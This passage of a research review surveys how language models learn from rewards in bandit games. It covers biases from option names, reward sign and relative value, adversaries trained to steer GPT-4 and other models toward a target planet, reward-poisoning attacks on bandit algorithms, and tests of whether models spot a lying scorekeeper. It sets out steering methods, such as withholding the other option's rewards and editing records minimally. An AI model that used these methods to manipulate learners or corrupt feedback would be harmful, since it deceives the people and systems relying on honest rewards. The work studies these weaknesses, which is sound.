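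Two experiments by Wang and colleagues weakly support the same pattern. In the later game, where each loss took away 100 coins, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash switched after losses more often than the models in the two-planet game, where a loss only meant finding no coins. But DeepSeek-V3.2 still rarely switched, and the two experiments also used different models and instructions.

*Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) changed the rewards used in training from 0 and 1 to −1 and 0, and its Llama and Qwen models failed to learn. This result is about weight updates, where a reward of zero for the right answer may leave nothing to reinforce, so it doesn't show how a model reacts to a negative reward in its prompt.

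Someone who can shift every reward but not reorder them can use the sign of the rewards to control exploration. A model tends to stay with its current option when the rewards are positive and to switch when they are negative. The sign doesn't determine which option the model settles on, so something else, such as an attractive name, has to bring it to the target first. Positive rewards can then keep it there even if the target is the worst of the three options. A controller could also report negative rewards until the model reaches the target and positive ones from then on. Austin and colleagues didn't test such a switch, which would already be a simple planned reward schedule.

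### Options that beat poor neighbors

A model can also value a reward more or less depending on what appears next to it. The main evidence is from 2024 and concerns models that are now several generations old. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral-8x7B on five bandit tasks.

Each task had a learning phase in which the options, described as slot machines, always appeared in the same pairs or groups of three. After every choice, the record listed what each machine in the group had paid, so the models had no need to explore. In a transfer test, the models then chose between all possible pairs, with no further rewards. A model that had learned only which machine won in its own group, and not how much each machine paid, would make mistakes on the new pairs.

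In a version with four machines, machine A pays about $15 and always appears with B, which pays about $18. Machine C pays about $21 and always appears with D, which pays about $24. In the record, B always beats A and C always loses to D. The model then has to choose between B and C. GPT-4 chose C in one of 57 runs, although C pays $3 more and the prompt includes every reward needed to work this out.

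To explain such choices, Hayes and colleagues added a step to the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Before a reward changes an option's value, the rule converts it to

v = (1 − ω) × (absolute score) + ω × (relative score)

The absolute score rescales the reward to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest rewards seen so far in the whole game. The relative score does the same with only the rewards from the current trial, so the higher reward in a pair gets 1 and the lower gets 0. The weight ω ranges from 0, where only the absolute score counts, to 1, where only the relative score counts.

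In the example, B has an absolute score of 1/3 and C has 2/3. B's value settles at (1 − ω)/3 + ω, and C's at 2(1 − ω)/3, so B's value is higher when ω is above 0.25. The average fitted ω was 0.11 with a plain record and 0.26 when each line of the record also included how much more one machine had paid than the other. At 0.26, the values of B and C are almost equal. With the average β of 11 in the transfer test, ω would have to be about 0.5 for the rule to choose B as often as GPT-4 did. Either the effect is much stronger in this case than the averages suggest, or the rule leaves something out.

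In four of the five tasks, rules with a relative part usually fitted the choices better than rules without one. In the remaining task, where every machine gave one point or nothing, the same mistake could also come from learning more from results that confirmed the model's current preference than from those that contradicted it. The fitted learning rates were about 0.49 and 0.16, respectively. With these rates, a machine that gives a point 40% of the time and is always the favorite of its pair settles at a value of about 0.68, while one that gives a point 60% of the time but is never the favorite settles at 0.32. This uneven weighting can't explain the dollar example, because rewards there vary by only about a dollar, too little for it to close a $3 gap.

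The models also favored machines that paid more than their partner on most trials over machines that paid more in total. In one pair, listed in an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024), one machine always paid $26, while the other paid $27 on 80% of trials and $12 on the rest, an average of $24. A controller could exploit this preference by making the target option pay a dollar more than the alternative on most trials and much less on a few.

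The layout of the record had a large effect in the group's first study, *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), which used eight machines in four pairs. The table shows how often the models chose the better machine, averaged over three choices in which the two machines differed by $3 and the worse one had been the winner of its pair.

| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
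| Plain record | 14% | 50% |
| Record states which machine paid more | 3% | 13% |
| Each reward on its own line | 82% | 49% |
| Model first rates its feelings about each machine | 26% | 60% |
| Model first estimates each machine's payoff | 92% | 84% |

The record in this study didn't show which machines the model had chosen, so a habit of repeating choices can't be the cause. Estimating the payoffs first nearly removed the problem, but a written comparison made it much worse. With the comparison, Llama chose an $18 machine over a $33 one in 24 of 30 runs.

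Comparisons in the text also changed the computation inside a network. Hayes and colleagues tested Gemma 7B, a model with no chat training. With a plain record, relative value predicted the activity of 3% of the units in the final layer. With comparisons, it predicted the activity of 72%, and the share that tracked absolute value fell from 19% to 2%.

The transfer test doesn't seem to have been repeated on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest later result comes from *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025), in which a language model repeatedly chose between a slow free road and a toll road. Adding a second toll road that was slower and more expensive than the first increased the first toll road's share of the traffic. The second toll road made the first look better, much as A did for B. But the first was visibly better in every respect, so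 this doesn't show that the model would misread a record of rewards. Current models often reason before they choose, which may have the same effect as asking for estimates, so the bias could now be much smaller.

### Reasoning and conversational models

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models three pairs of gambles. One pair offered an 80% chance of $5,000 or a certain $3,500. They changed the order of the options, turned the gains into losses, and either stated the odds or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs.

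The order of the options often changed the choices of the conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). It hardly affected GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are trained to reason before answering. These reasoning models nearly always took the option with the higher expected payoff. Their choices had a correlation of 0.86 to 1.00 with those of a perfect calculator, compared with below 0.5 for the conversational models.

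Whether the payoffs were gains or losses had a similar effect. Someone who goes by expected payoff prefers an 80% chance of winning $5,000, worth $4,000 on average, to a certain $3,500. If both amounts are losses, the same person takes the certain loss. The reasoning models consistently switched in this way, but the conversational models did not. When Ge and colleagues fitted a choice rule to GPT-4.1, its choices between losses looked random when the prompt stated the odds, and its choices between gains looked random when the prompt listed past payoffs. Some of the fitted values are at the limits of the allowed range, so their exact sizes mean little.

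Replacing the odds with a list of payoffs moved the conversational models much further from the calculator than it moved GPT-5.1 or DeepSeek-R1, but smaller open reasoning models also changed a lot. Part of the shift may come from models reading the list correctly. The options in one pair are worth $33 and $32.64 on average, so which one looks better in a list of 20 payoffs depends on chance.

Pairs of open models suggest that the difference comes from training. Qwen and OLMo models trained for mathematical reasoning were in the first group, and their conversational versions were in the other. The OLMo models already differed this way after the first stage of fine-tuning. But models trained for mathematical reasoning usually also write out their reasoning before they answer, so the comparison can't show whether the training or the written reasoning causes the difference. Most conversational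 models came closer to the calculator when asked for a one-sentence explanation, but often not as close when asked for a mathematical one.

The study tested one-off choices on only three pairs of gambles, and six of the 20 models were intermediate versions of OLMo. No model had to react to the result of its own choice, so the study is good evidence about sensitivity to wording but indirect evidence about learning from rewards.

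Newer work suggests that presentation affects a model's answers even when it reasons. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) measured the direction of six biases in seven models as the amount of reasoning increased. Anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number, ran the same way as in people. Four of the others, including framing, tended to run the opposite way, so a test for only the human pattern could miss them. How a question asks for a preference can also change recent models' answers. The 2026 forum post *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports that Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and two other models often picked the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one.

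### Which details have the strongest evidence

The evidence is strongest for option names. When Austin and colleagues changed only the names, regret in two models shifted by most of its possible range. In an independent 2024 experiment, Monea and colleagues also found that labels matter, because past attempts without verdicts stopped helping once the labels had no meaning.

The sign of the reward ranks next. The comparison is just as well controlled, and the effect on OLMo and Qwen is nearly as large, but the evidence comes from one study and the effect mostly disappears in Gemini.

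The evidence on the comparison set covers five tasks and four models, with 30 runs per condition, compared with ten in the main tests of names and sign. It still ranks lower for anyone interested in current models, because all of it except the traffic study predates 2025 and asking models for estimates removed most of the effect.

Several groups have found that the order of options affects which one a model chooses. In the rule that Hayes and colleagues fitted, the first option in the list gets a bonus that gives it a 76% chance of being chosen when two options have equal value. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that early options increasingly dominate as the list gets longer, and the models in the two-planet game nearly always began with Planet X. However, most of these tests had no rewards, and the reasoning models in Ge and colleagues' study were almost unaffected by order.

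The evidence on how to present past results is mixed. In *Semantic Bandits*, Qwen3-32B did better when the prompt gave averages than when it listed every round. On the farm with random names, its regret was 0.15 with the averages and 0.38 with the list. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' longer games, chance could explain the advantage of a summary, and putting each reward on its own line helped GPT-4 Turbo but not Llama. The order of results, which averages hide, also matters according to *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025), which found that models learning from experience gave too much weight to the latest outcomes.

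Written reasoning comes last, although researchers have studied it more than most of the other details. It made exploration more directed in Zhang and colleagues' two-option task, but a medium amount of reasoning made GPT-5 mini worse at searching a tree of rewards. Many comparisons change the model or its training along with the amount of reasoning. Reasoning probably helps a model read a record correctly, but the evidence doesn't show that it reliably leads the model to try options missing from the record.

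## Can a planned reward schedule make a model prefer a chosen option?

In the two-planet game, someone has to decide which planet would give a reward on each trip, and this plan is called the reward schedule. A person who can't change the names, signs or layout in a prompt may still control the schedule. Using only the timing of rewards, they might be able to get a model to choose the option they want, called the target. Psychologists tried this on people first, and the main experiment on language models uses their task and rules.

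### A competition to steer people

The rules come from a contest that *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced to researchers. A person makes 100 choices between two options, one of which is the target, and learns after each choice whether it earned a reward. The schedule's designer must assign exactly 25 rewards to each option but can place them on any trials. The schedule that draws the most choices to the target wins. Someone who always chooses the same option collects 25 rewards whichever option it is, so a designer can't simply make the target more valuable.

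About 6 × 10⁴⁶ schedules satisfy these rules. An obvious one puts all the target's rewards at the start and all the other option's rewards at the end. Dan and Loewenstein compared it with optimized schedules on a simulated chooser that used Q-learning, which in this task works much like the Rescorla-Wagner rule. They optimized some schedules for Q-learning and others for CATIE, a different model of human choice. Schedules were either fixed before the game began or adaptive, with each trial's rewards depending on the choices so far.

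| Schedule, tested on a simulated Q-learner | Choices of the target |
|---|---|
| Target's rewards first, the other option's last | 55% |
| Fixed, optimized for Q-learning | 64% |
| Adaptive, optimized for Q-learning | 70% |
| Fixed, optimized for CATIE | 53% |
| Adaptive, optimized for CATIE | 52% |

Optimization helped only when it assumed the right kind of chooser. With the wrong one, it did slightly worse than the obvious schedule.

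The contest then tested the entries on more than 3,000 people, and the published accounts of it seem to conflict. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) concludes that schedules based on quantitative models succeeded most. According to Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the winner used CATIE and beat entries based on Q-learning or intuition. But *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) reports that a rule written by hand, without any fitted model of choice, beat every other entry, drawing 69.8% of choices to the target.

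The likely explanation is that the contest had separate tracks for fixed and adaptive schedules. The handwritten rule was adaptive, and in the paper by Shani-Narkiss and colleagues, the best fixed schedule reached about 65%. Even among fixed schedules, using a quantitative model seems to help only a little. *Behind RaCaS*, the same team's informal account, reports about 64% for a fixed schedule they designed by intuition, which was not significantly different from the winner.

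Their adaptive rule worked by rewarding the target in a pattern. In the first 11 trials, every second choice of the target earned a reward. Later it was every third, then every fourth, and by the middle of the game every fifth. After that, rewards became more frequent again. Choosing the other option interrupted the pattern. That option had rewards only on trials when the target also had one, or at the very end, so people who tried it usually got no reward.

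Shani-Narkiss and colleagues think people stayed partly because they liked the regularity. But the rule also made the other option look worse than it was, and the contest can't separate the two effects. The people the rule steered earned about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28.

### Training a program to do the steering

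In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan replaced the human designer with a trained program. They trained a small network, the learner model, to predict a person's next choice from earlier choices and rewards. It needed only ten units for the two-option task. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to set the rewards in games against the learner model, where it could practice as often as necessary. Finally, the adversary played against real people.

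In practice games on the two-option task, the target option's share of choices ranged from about 50% to 80%, depending on the adversary's training settings. Dezfouli and colleagues also used their method on a task in which people had to hold back a response, and on a game about trusting a partner with money. The method shaped people's behavior in all three tasks.

### The same method on four language models

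In *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues applied this method to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The task was the two-planet game with 100 trials, and Planet X was always the target.

The first stage recorded ordinary play, with each planet having a 25% chance of giving a reward on any trial. GPT-4 played 100 games and the other models played 200 each.

In the second stage, the researchers trained a separate learner model to predict each language model's recorded choices. Each learner was a recurrent network, which keeps an internal state that it updates after every trial. It took in the latest choice and its result, and output the probability that the language model would choose each planet on the next trial.

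The third stage trained an adversary against each learner model by deep Q-learning, in which a network learns by trial and error which actions lead to the most reward later. The adversary read the learner model's internal state, set the rewards for both planets, and earned a point whenever the learner model chose X. Each planet could give only 25 rewards, and if the adversary held back too many, the program forced it to hand them out in the last trials.

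The finished adversary then played against the language model itself. The learner model now only followed the language model's choices, updating its internal state so that the adversary could keep predicting what would come next. The table gives the share of trips to X. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of trips to Y that the adversary eliminated.

| Model | X, random rewards | X, adversary | Trips to Y eliminated |
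|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% | 54% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 38% | 94% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% | 87% |

Three of the four models ended up much more one-sided than the people in the contest, who chose the target option 69.8% of the time under the best schedule. GPT-3.5 was close to the human figure, and it also behaved most like people under random rewards. It switched after a loss 10 to 17 percentage points less often than people did, while the gap for the other three models was 35 to 46 points. With only four models, this correlation is weak, but it is in the expected direction, since a model that rarely switches should be easier to keep on one option.

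### How the adversary spends the other planet's rewards

The adversary gets around the rule of 25 rewards each by assigning rewards to Y when the model is about to choose X. Y still has as many rewards as X, but the model gets no feedback about the ones it misses. The opening of an invented game shows how this works.

| Trial | X would pay | Y would pay | Model goes to | Model finds | Rewards left, X / Y |
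|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | Y | nothing | 24 / 25 |
| 2 | yes | no | X | coins | 23 / 25 |
| 3 | yes | no | X | coins | 22 / 25 |
| 4 | no | yes | X | nothing | 22 / 24 |
| 5 | no | yes | X | nothing | 22 / 23 |
| 6 | yes | no | X | coins | 21 / 23 |
| 7 | no | yes | X | nothing | 21 / 22 |
| 8 | no | yes | X | nothing | 21 / 21 |

After eight trials, each planet has used four rewards, but the model's record lists three finds in seven trips to X and one empty trip to Y. Every entry is true, but the record is biased because it includes only rewards from the planet the model chose on each trial.

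The sample games that Zhang and colleagues show follow this plan. Against GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3, the adversary gave out many of X's rewards early, then gave out the rest occasionally, particularly when the model seemed about to leave X. It could discard Y's rewards with little risk because these models rarely went back to check Y.

GPT-3.5 required more intervention. When it switched to Y, the adversary rewarded X again to bring it back. Toward the end, the rewards for X ran out and GPT-3.5 began to switch, which partly explains why it chose X only 68% of the time.

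### Would a simple schedule have done as well?

The experiment compares a trained adversary with random rewards. It doesn't include a fixed schedule, such as one that rewards X at the start, so it can't show how much training the adversary contributed. The results under random rewards suggest that training may have contributed very little for three of the models.

Zhang and colleagues report that without an adversary, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 strongly favored one planet in each game, sometimes X and sometimes Y, with an average consistency of 0.94. This figure appears to be the share of trips to the planet that the model favored in that game. If so, the adversary determined which planet the models favored but didn't make them more one-sided, since they gave 93% and 95% of their trips to X when it was present.

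That side seems to depend on the first few trips. The models tried both planets at first and settled soon after finding coins. The careless explorer from the earlier sections, who stays on the first planet where it finds coins, would make 57% of its trips to X if it always started there and 43% if it always started at Y. GPT-4 (57%), DeepSeek-V3 (62%) and Gemini-1.5 (38%) were each within five percentage points of one of these figures. GPT-3.5, the model that kept switching planets, was further off at 30%.

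One schedule that needs no training or prediction rewards X on each of the first five trials and Y on none of them, then distributes all the remaining rewards at random over the other 95 trials. The careless explorer would find a reward on X by the second trial at the latest and choose X on at least 99% of trials.

The planner would do much worse with a different kind of chooser. Suppose a model starts at X, always stays after a reward, and leaves after 3% of its losses throughout the game, the average rate Wang and colleagues measured for two later models. It would drift back toward an even split and choose X only about 62% of the time. It would then be worth training an adversary that saved some rewards for when the model was likely to switch. But that kind of chooser would rarely produce games as one-sided as those Zhang and colleagues recorded, so the simple schedule would probably work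 nearly as well as the trained adversary on GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.

Two extra conditions would settle this with little extra work. One is the head start just described. In the other, the experimenter replays the schedule that the adversary produced in one game, unchanged, in a new game. If the replay works as well as the live adversary, reacting to the model's choices added nothing. In people, reacting did seem to help, since the best adaptive rule beat the best fixed schedule by about five points.

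### What the starting preferences hide

The gains in the table are not directly comparable because the models started from different baselines. DeepSeek-V3 gained 33 of a possible 38 points. GPT-3.5 gained 38 of a possible 70, so its gain was larger even though the adversary controlled it less.

The averages also don't show how individual games went. With a consistency of 0.94, an average of 62% means that DeepSeek-V3 favored X in roughly 64% of its games. For GPT-4 the figure was about 58%, which could easily be an even split given only 100 games. The adversary therefore had to change the outcome of about four games in ten, since the rest would have gone to X anyway. The result for Gemini-1.5 is the most convincing because the model had a clear tendency toward Y, and the adversary still raised its choice of X to 94%.

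Since X was the target in every game, the experiment doesn't show whether the adversary could have steered the models to Y equally well. Running half the games with Y as the target would show this and cancel out any preference the models have for a name or a position in the prompt.

The experiment has other limits. The models gave one-letter answers, so they couldn't write down that they hadn't tried Y for fifty trials. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and the 93–95% figure may not hold for current ones. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, which switched options more readily after losses in the reversal game, might be harder to keep on X. The experiment also doesn't test whether a preference for X would survive in a saved record or carry over to a new task with different names.

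### Learning from rewards or failing to check

A model that favors the planet where it found coins is behaving as a reward learner should. In the example's first eight trials, the model found coins on three of its seven trips to X and none on its single trip to Y. Choosing X on trial 9 is therefore sensible, and it would be odd to call it a weakness.

Always choosing X earns 25 rewards over the whole game, and so does always choosing Y. A model that always chooses the adversary's target therefore has no regret against the better of the two fixed choices. It could have earned more only by switching planets at the right times.

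The schedule is weak after this point, because one empty trip is very little evidence about Y and a careful learner would check again. With the same settings as in the earlier examples, UCB goes to Y on trial 9, and Thompson sampling goes there with a probability of one in three. The case for checking becomes stronger later. If the record grows to 60 trips to X with 20 finds, and still only one trip to Y, Thompson sampling tries Y with a probability of 44%. UCB goes to Y and, if it finds nothing, keeps going until it has tried Y five times in all. A model that stays on X throughout isn't following the evidence, because it has almost none about Y.

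The simulated Q-learner from the contest gives a rough idea of how much each part contributes. It follows rewards but also explores partly at random, and the best adaptive schedule brought it to 70%, the same level as people. The further 23 to 25 points for GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 would then come mostly from not checking the other option. This comparison is loose, since a Q-learner with a higher inverse temperature would explore less and might be easier to steer. A better comparison would test UCB, Thompson sampling and a language model, each against an adversary trained for it.

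Checking doesn't necessarily protect a chooser either. UCB follows a formula, so an adversary that knows the formula can predict each visit to Y and withhold the reward. Random visits are harder to counter. If a chooser goes to Y on a random tenth of its trips, it will find two or three of Y's 25 rewards wherever the adversary puts them, which is the same rate of reward per visit as X offers.

### Standard algorithms can be steered too

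Mathematical work on bandit algorithms shows that an attacker can exploit good learning. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who sees which arm the learner picks and the reward it produces, then decides what reward to pass on to the learner. The attacker wants the learner to choose a target arm nearly always, even though another arm is better, while keeping the total change to the rewards small.

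An attacker can make the learner choose the target with much less intervention by lowering the rewards of the other arms than by raising the target's. Once the other arms look bad, the learner rarely tries them, so the attacker rarely has to change a reward. If the attacker raised the target's rewards instead, it would have to change them in nearly every round, because a successful attack makes the learner choose the target that often.

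The attacker doesn't need to know the arms' true averages. Whenever the learner tries an arm other than the target, the attacker lowers that reward just enough to keep

average of this arm ≤ average of the target − 2β(N)

where the averages are the ones the learner sees, N is the number of times it has chosen the target, and β(N) is a margin for error that shrinks as N grows. The margin ensures that the target still looks better later, even if its own average falls through bad luck.

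For a learner that takes the best-looking arm except for occasional random choices, Jun and colleagues prove that with high probability the cost grows no faster than

(Δ₁ + … + Δ_K) log T + σK√(log T)

apart from constants and even slower-growing factors. For T rounds and K arms, Δᵢ is how much better arm i is than the target (or zero if it isn't better), and σ measures the noise in the rewards. The result assumes that the random choices become rarer over time, in proportion to 1/t in round t. For UCB the cost also grows with log T, though the noise counts for more.

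The logarithm comes from those random choices. In one of their simulations, the learner had two arms and chose at random with probability 1/t in round t. Over 10,000 rounds, that gives about ten random choices, about half of which land on the better arm. The attacker has to act only in those few rounds. The learner chose the worse arm 9,994 times with the attack and 6 times without it. In a simulation of ten million rounds, a UCB learner chose the worse arm in all but two rounds with the attack and in 156 rounds without it.

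Suppose planet X yields coins on 75% of trips and planet Y on 25%, and an attacker who wants the learner to choose Y reports every trip to X as empty. UCB, with the same settings as before, would make only about eight of 100 trips to X. The attacker would have to hide about six finds of coins, and the learner's regret would be about 46, close to the maximum of 50. This attacker misreports results by hiding coins the learner found, whereas the adversary in Zhang and colleagues' game never misreported a result.

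Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, extend the result to any bandit algorithm whose average regret per round falls toward zero. Their attacker doesn't need to know which algorithm it faces, and the total change it makes to the rewards still grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The attack works because it makes the target the best arm in the rewards that the learner receives, and an algorithm with low regret has to find the best arm. An algorithm that learns better is therefore steered to the target more reliably.

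Liu and Shroff also study an attacker who edits a stored record just before the learner updates on it, which is closer to editing the history in a prompt. For several standard algorithms, a computer can quickly find the smallest edit that works by solving an optimization problem. Suppose a record shows eight finds in ten trips to X and two in ten to Y. An attacker who can report any amount would give Y the higher average by lowering each result from X by slightly more than 0.3 and raising each result from Y by the same amount. If each result can only be a coin or nothing, the attacker has to reverse seven of the twenty results.

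These results depend on strong assumptions. The attacker sees the choice before setting the reward, and Jun and colleagues place no limit on how far it can change a single reward. Under those conditions, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) presents an attack on UCB whose total change to the rewards grows only with the square root of log T. When rewards must stay between 0 and 1, *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (2021) proves that no attack with a total change growing more slowly than log T can force large regret on UCB. An attack of order log T is still enough, which is a very small total change over a million rounds.

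Steering does not require rewards with fixed odds. Some algorithms are built for rewards that may follow no stable pattern. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves that an attacker can steer any of these that has low long-run regret, while the average change to the rewards per round becomes negligible. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who faces a series of learners and at first knows neither them nor the environment. The attacker gives the early learners rewards by coin flip. Since no action then looks better than any other, they try everything, and the attacker learns about the environment by watching. It uses this knowledge to steer the later learners.

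These theorems don't directly cover language models, because the proofs need a learner with low long-run regret, and the models in earlier bandit experiments often got stuck on a bad arm. The attackers' positions also differ, since Zhang and colleagues' adversary had to rely on a prediction of the next choice and couldn't give X more rewards than Y. Jun and colleagues point to concurrent work in which the attacker must also commit before the choice, and a randomized algorithm can resist. The theory does show that exploring as well as UCB wouldn't make a model safe from steering, because the model would then learn what the attacker wants it to learn.

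### When the adversary wants money

In the planet game, the adversary gains when the model visits X, and the model loses little. In Zhang and colleagues' other experiment, a ten-round trust game, the two sides' interests conflict. The model is the investor and receives 20 units in each round. It can send any part of this to a trustee, and the experimenter triples the amount sent. The trustee then returns 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the tripled amount. An investor who never sends anything ends with 200 units.

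The researchers again recorded each model's play, this time against a trustee that made random repayments, and trained a learner model on the record. They then trained two adversaries to play the trustee, one to maximize its own earnings and the other to make both sides' earnings equal. Each language model played 50 games against each adversary. The results for people come from Dezfouli and colleagues' experiment.

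The models ranked very differently than in the planet game. GPT-3.5, which had been the hardest to steer, lost the most. The selfish adversary took an average of 377 units from it, compared with 273 from people. To lose that much, GPT-3.5 must have sent at least 126 of its 200 units, and it kept investing heavily even when it got little back.

Against Gemini-1.5, the adversary earned 205 units and the model earned 224. These totals imply that Gemini sent about 115 of its 200 units and got back about 40% of the tripled amount. It ended up with 24 units more than if it had sent nothing. The adversary influenced Gemini by returning enough to keep it investing, which is hard to call exploitation.

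GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 earned more than the adversary. They rarely invested more than 10 units, even after a trustee had returned 80–100%. The adversary occasionally had to make high repayments to keep them investing, so it made little profit.

Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-3.5's investments started high and reacted weakly to repayments. This could explain its losses more simply than the willingness to explore that they connect to those losses. DeepSeek-V3's investments reacted even less, but they started low. A model that ignores feedback stays close to its initial choices, so whether an adversary can profit depends on what those choices are. In the planet game, DeepSeek-V3 had no strong initial preference between the planets, and a few early coins were enough to create one. In the trust game, it invested cautiously from the start, and ten rounds of repayments hardly changed that.

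This caution lowered earnings in games with the fair-minded adversary. People invested heavily with it, and both sides earned a lot. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 reduced their investments as the game went on, even when the adversary made moderate repayments, and both sides earned less than when people played. With GPT-3.5, which invested freely from the start, the adversary repaid little in the early rounds and had to return more later to even out the earnings.

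## Do models notice when the feedback is false?

The adversary that steered models to planet X decided which trips would find coins, but it never misreported a reward. Someone who controls the feedback could also report coins that the explorer didn't find, or hide coins that it did. A broken sensor or a bug in a scoring program can have the same effect. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treats all these cases as one problem, reward corruption, in which the reward a learner sees can differ from the reward its choice earned.

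### Two explanations for the same reports

Suppose a player chooses between two buttons, M and W. Exactly one of them earns a point in each round, and a scorekeeper reports the result. The six rounds below follow a sample history in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026).

| Round | Button | Reported points | True points if the buttons swapped | True points if the scorekeeper lies |
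|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | W | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | M | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | W | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | M | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | W | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The reports flip after round 4. This could be because W is now rewarded instead of M and the scorekeeper is reporting accurately, or because M is still rewarded and the scorekeeper has started to report the opposite of every result. Both explanations predict the same report in every later round, so playing longer doesn't help tell them apart.

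A player may still have a reason to favor one explanation. If the buttons swap in 10% of games and the scorekeeper starts lying in 1%, independently, then a swap is the right explanation for about 92% of flips. Playing more rounds doesn't change that figure, because it depends only on what the player assumed beforehand.

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version. They write the reported reward in situation s as C_s(Ṙ(s)), where Ṙ(s) is the true reward, between 0 and 1, and C_s is the corruption function. Every such world has a counterpart with true reward 1 − Ṙ(s) and a corruption function that turns x into C_s(1 − x). The two changes cancel out, so the reports are identical and the learner behaves the same way in both worlds. Its total true rewards in the two worlds add up to the number of rounds. Over 100 more rounds of the button game, always pressing W earns 100 points in one world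 and none in the other, and no strategy can guarantee more than 50. In general, every strategy's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest possible regret.

This result allows any kind of corruption, which is a very pessimistic assumption. But even if at most two situations can have false rewards, a learner that knows this and tries to allow for it can still lose almost everything, because it can't tell which two they are. With ten suspect situations, its average loss per step can reach 0.9 out of a possible 1.

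The learner normally observes the reward for a situation only when it is in that situation, so it needs another source of information to detect a falsely high reward. Everitt and colleagues show that it can learn the true rewards if it can also check each one from a situation known to give true reports, or from enough separate situations. If at most q of these situations give false reports, more than 2q reports guarantee that most are true. Three reports are therefore enough if at most one is false. If all three could be false in the same way, the learner again has no reliable way to detect the error.

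### One check that settles the case

Nik Khah tested whether language models use such a check. The prompt states that all reports were accurate through round 4. After that, the buttons may have swapped, the scorekeeper may have started lying, both may have happened, or neither. Once the scorekeeper starts lying, it never stops. These four cases produce only two different histories. If the reports flip, either the buttons swapped or the scorekeeper is lying, but not both. If they don't flip, either both happened or neither did.

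The members of each pair differ in one extra line, the verified record. It might show that button M actually gave 0 points in round 5 and that the scorekeeper had reported 0. These numbers match, so the scorekeeper is honest and the buttons must have swapped.

The experiment used three open models from 2024, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B. They read 64 versions of the game, each in four wordings, and answered with a letter for "honest" or "lying". As a reading test, other prompts left out the record and stated outright what had happened. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the record, with the reading test score in brackets.

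| Situation | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, nothing changed | 84 (100) | 62 (100) | 74 (96) |
| Honest, buttons swapped | 76 (96) | 42 (89) | 52 (74) |
| Lying, buttons unchanged | 93 (100) | 100 (100) | 99.6 (100) |
| Lying, buttons swapped | 94 (99) | 100 (100) | 99.6 (98) |

The models caught nearly every lying scorekeeper, but a model that always answered "lying" would too. Qwen 72B accused every lying scorekeeper, but it also accused honest ones 38% of the time when nothing had changed and 58% of the time when the buttons had swapped. It accused only about half of the honest scorekeepers overall, so it did use the record, though it still accused far too readily.

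When the reports hadn't flipped, adding a record that confirmed the scorekeeper was honest made the two larger models more likely to wrongly answer "lying". Qwen 72B's rate rose from 19% to 38% and Llama's from 16% to 26%, while Qwen 32B's fell from 36% to 16%. Perhaps the two larger models treat the presence of a check as a sign that something is wrong. Similarly, when the prompt already stated that the scorekeeper was honest, adding a record that agreed with the scorekeeper lowered Llama's accuracy from 96% to 71%.

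Nik Khah discounts several of these figures. Two rules, set before the runs, were meant to catch unreliable results. A model should score at least 90% on the reading test, and it should not do better with the record alone than with the record and the stated answer together. The rules didn't specify whether they applied to a model's average or to each situation, and Nik Khah admits to first choosing the interpretation that made the result look better. Under the stricter interpretation, the figures for honest scorekeepers with swapped buttons don't count for Qwen 72B or Llama, which scored 89% and 74% on the reading test. Llama's figure for "nothing changed" fails the second rule, as does one of its figures for liars, by a single answer. The results that still count come from two models in one family. They are the 38% for Qwen 72B and all the results for Qwen 32B, which wrongly accused 16%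 and 24% of honest scorekeepers.

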